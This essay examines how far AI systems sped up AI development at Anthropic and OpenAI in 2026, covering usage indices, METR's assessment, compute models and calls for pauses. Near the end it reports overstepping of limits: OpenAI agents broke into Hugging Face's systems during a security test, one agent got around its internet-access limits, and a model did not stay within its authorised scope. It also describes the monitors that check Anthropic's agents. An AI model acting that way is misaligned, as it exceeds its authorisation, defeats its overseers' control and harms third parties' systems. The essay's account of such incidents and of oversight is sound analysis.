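In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI development work Claude does. The index rates tasks on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a person. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area.

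Anthropic calls the index a prototype. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company built it from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the index would be too high if those models overrated AI's role.

Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, it doesn't measure speed. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the staff's time and now take none, while everything else takes as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain would be smaller if Claude mostly led tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, and larger if it also sped up the tasks it only collaborated on.

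Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that the number of lines each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But more lines don't always mean more work done, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

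Anthropic's October study of its staff found a similar limit. By August, interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report, points out that these hours include computation and tool use whether or not they produce anything useful. In some teams, reading everything Claude wrote in these sessions could take more than half the working week. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

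OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This definition leaves out much of what makes research hard, including choosing the task. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

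*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on OpenAI's staff. Everyone who wrote it works for OpenAI or under contract to it. The paper compares how much text people got from Codex and from ChatGPT. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the combined output for OpenAI's workers, 63.3 per cent for business customers and 16.5 per cent for individuals. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 13 times for the median employee in a legal role.

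This shows that OpenAI's researchers changed how they work within a few months, but not that they discovered 50 times as much, or even twice as much, because output also grows when an agent writes longer programs or makes several failed attempts. OpenAI's workers also have little reason to limit their use of the models, because the company sets no cap. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the company is an unusually favourable place for agents and that its usage isn't typical.

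For much of 2026, the effect on results looked far smaller than the increase in use. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, although a smaller but substantial increase was still possible. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's models were improving faster on benchmarks than at the work its researchers do.

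### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders a better view. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate R&D well before it could do all the work.

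For the new assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on training, computing power, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The unreleased models mattered because they showed progress the public couldn't yet see. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models had finished training between July and October.

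METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It then compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. The result depends on the method:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
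| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The last two rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The low end of that range would mean the pace has hardly changed, while 1.9 times would mean Anthropic made progress in one year that would previously have taken nearly two.

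Estimating how much of the increase AI caused is harder, because nobody can observe the same company without AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the increase to AI. It thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and METR heard of few contributions that AI made entirely by itself.

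The assessment has other weaknesses. The index measures well-defined tasks with easily verified results, and performance on these may be improving faster than on messier work. Infobae also notes METR's concern that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

Readers can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR saw the internal data and reached its own conclusions, so its assessment is still much stronger evidence than a count of tokens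 or lines of code.

### Researchers and computing power

METR gives little weight to the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff guessed that AI made them about 12 times as productive. But even if the staff were right, the company wouldn't improve its models 12 times as fast, because AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose the pace of progress depends on effective labour, *L*, which counts both people and the help they get from AI, and on computing power for experiments, *E*:

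pace = *L*^0.4 × *E*^0.6

If AI triples effective labour and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 3^0.4, or about 1.55. If the company triples its computing power instead, the factor is 3^0.6, or about 1.93. Tripling both triples the pace. With 12 times the effective labour and the same computing power, the pace rises by a factor of about 2.7.

AI labour also uses some of the chips that experiments need. If the agents that triple effective labour take a tenth of the experiments' computing power, the pace of progress rises to only 1.46 times its original level. The agents' share of computing power may be growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

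The exponents are only illustrative, and economists dispute their values. One way to estimate them is from spending, since an input's exponent should equal its share of the budget if a company divides its budget efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which would suggest a labour exponent near 0.33. But that estimate predates the coding agents of 2026, and developers haven't published what they now spend on people, experiments and AI labour.

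The form of the equation is also uncertain. It assumes that more labour always helps a little, however scarce computing power is. Extra labour may add almost nothing if every useful idea needs a large experiment and the chips are already busy, but it may add a great deal if better researchers can learn as much from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power was inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of each, which would be informative but expensive.

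### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Faster AI development produces better models, which can speed up AI development again. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but some use the term for any such feedback and others only for AI that improves itself with no human help (METR, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether the acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even after the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing.

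Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same level of ability with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. Greater efficiency makes the next AI model more capable, and that model adds to research effort, which raises efficiency further. But new ideas tend to get harder to find, which slows the process.

The acceleration sustains itself if each trip around this loop produces an improvement at least as large as the last. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three numbers:

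return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points from greater efficiency > 1

The return to research compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They estimate the third number at 6.5, which means that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency is multiplied by 2.7. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

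To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers had recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

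Suppose someone makes training 1 per cent more efficient, which raises the index by about 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, effort rises by about 0.6 per cent, which leads to another 0.6 per cent of efficiency. The next round adds about 0.36 per cent, and the whole series comes to about 2.5 per cent. The feedback more than doubles the original improvement, but each round adds less than the one before. If each point raised research effort by more than 15 per cent, each round would add more than the one before.

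Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and its result could change in either direction. They think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The estimate is also about people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. With a labour exponent of 0.4, a fourfold gain in labour would multiply research effort by 1.74, or raise it by about 3.5 per cent per point.

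However, one of the estimates they cite puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7 per cent, so the original 9 per cent would be enough. The gain per point has probably been rising too, since an improvement to a model that can already write working code helps researchers more than the same improvement to one that can't.

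METR's later finding doesn't show that Anthropic has passed the threshold, because the company's computing power kept growing throughout the period, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without that growth. The staff polls would be more worrying if they were reliable. They suggest that reported productivity doubled in a few months, which would be a gain of more than 15 per cent per point if the newest model scored less than about five points above the previous one. But these self-reports are too rough to show whether Anthropic has passed the threshold.

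The acceleration could also start and then stall:

- AI may improve only some of the algorithms. If half the computing cost of training comes from a process that AI can't improve, progress on the other half can at most double overall efficiency.
- Some improvements have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip.
- New methods may work well only in very large training runs, so developers would still need more computing power to benefit from them.
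- Models may run short of useful training data, though AI could help to produce more.

Models may become very good at improving AI without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues expect faster progress where results are easy to verify, as in software and mathematics, than in less self-contained fields. A microbiologist, for example, might get a much better coding agent but wait just as long to find a drug target that works.

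METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Cunningham and colleagues likewise don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Would companies build research assistants anyway?

If research assistants speed up AI development, people who worry about its dangers have a reason to hesitate before improving them. Many of these people work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. A common argument among them is that commercial demand will produce capable research assistants whatever safety researchers do, so they lose little by using or improving the assistants.

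The argument builds on proposals from the early 2020s. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested building a system just capable and trustworthy enough to help with alignment research, then using it to align its more powerful successors, so that people wouldn't have to solve the whole problem themselves. He developed the case later that year in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The case depends heavily on the idea that evaluating research is easier than producing it.

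*Cyborgism* (2023), an essay by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous writer janus, proposed that people use language models to extend their own thinking while keeping control of its direction, rather than hand research to autonomous agents. The essay also warned that tools built for alignment could speed up the development of more capable AI.

The "anyway" argument depends on how much safety researchers' work on AI assistants speeds up AI development. Suppose dangerously capable AI is 24 months away, and safety researchers finish one unit of work a month. AI assistance makes them 1.3 times as productive, but their work on the assistants also makes AI development 1.05 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They now have about 23 months and finish almost 30 units of work instead of 24. If their work on the assistants made AI development 1.5 times as fast, they would have only 16 months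 and would finish about 21 units, fewer than if they had not worked on the assistants.

Safety researchers benefit on balance when their own research speeds up more than they speed up everyone else's. Only the acceleration they cause counts against them, and according to the argument, this is tiny because companies would build the tools anyway. This is convincing for a safety researcher who buys a Claude subscription. Her payment is too small to matter to Anthropic, and if she refuses to use the model, she loses the benefit while AI development continues at almost the same pace.

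The argument is less convincing when a safety team invents a better way to train research agents, because the developer may use the method throughout the company and its rivals may copy it. Small contributions also add up. If 20 teams each speed up AI development by 1 per cent, the combined effect is about 22 per cent (1.01²⁰), even though each team could truthfully call its own share minor.

Another objection is that a month lost just before the dangerous system arrives may be worth more than an extra month's work today, because that is when safety researchers will have their best assistants and the most relevant models to study. Supporters can reply that safety researchers will use those assistants better if they have practised on earlier ones.

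### Which research speeds up first?

The calculation also assumes that AI helps safety research at least as much as it helps the rest of AI development, and there are reasons to doubt this. An engineer who wants a model to train faster can measure the result within hours, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the best. Some safety questions can't be measured this way. Even if a model behaves well in every test, researchers still have to work out whether it would behave well when it isn't being tested.

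If Leike is right that evaluation is easier than generation, people could let AI produce many ideas and pick out the good ones, provided experts can recognise them. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments competently but still drew conclusions that experts rejected. An alignment proposal with the same faults could be more dangerous than a weak conference paper, because a developer might rely on it.

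In August 2026, Anthropic reported on its automated alignment researchers, agents that work on safety problems. The report is somewhat encouraging because it indicates that agents can usefully attempt some of these problems. But it is Anthropic's account of its own agents, and it doesn't settle whether agents help safety research as much as they help other AI research.

According to Anthropic's figures for one week in July, safety took around 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI development work, but about 12 per cent of the part that AI itself directed. Computing power spent on safety was therefore roughly twice as likely to be directed by AI as computing power spent on other work. This rough comparison suggests that Anthropic's safety researchers were no slower than their colleagues to delegate work to agents.

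The remaining 88 per cent of AI-directed computing power went to other AI development work, and the figures cover a single week, so they don't show that safety research gained more overall. Raj also notes Anthropic's warning that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing many chips.

Automated monitoring is a more routine use of AI for safety. Anthropic had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, far too many for people to watch. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the monitors miss.

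### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

Developers slowed down at times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. This is evidence against the "anyway" argument's assumption that nobody can resist commercial demand.

Earlier calls for a pause had achieved little. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to stop work on powerful new models for six months. Gizmodo notes that no firm policy followed, and that Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company a few months later.

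In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development. It wanted a slowdown that the leading developers would join and others could verify, since a company that paused alone would mostly give its rivals time to catch up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI had argued the day before Anthropic's post that democratic governments should set the rules. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public days before its call. Critics have long accused the company of advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are.

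The clearest pauses came from OpenAI. In July, during a security test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

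These decisions had a commercial cost, so they are better evidence of restraint than a public statement would be. But two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, and a company that planned for its old pace and now works twice as fast could make up the lost time in another two weeks.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. However, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that companies could pace themselves safely, while President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

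Anthropic kept training models in the meantime. METR was inside the company when Amodei published his essay, and two of the unreleased models it examined finished training between August and October. Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down together, so this isn't necessarily hypocritical, but it shows how hard it is for a company to act on its concerns while its rivals continue.

Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work within the company. The evaluators wouldn't slow AI development by themselves, but governments and rival companies would more easily trust an agreement to do so if outsiders could check whether everyone was complying. METR's assessment began before that commitment, and its redactions show how much a developer may still want to withhold.

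Local opposition may slow the industry more than any of these promises would. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. If AI research depends on computing power as heavily as in the example with exponents of 0.4 and 0.6, a shortage of data centres would limit how much even very capable research agents could speed it up.
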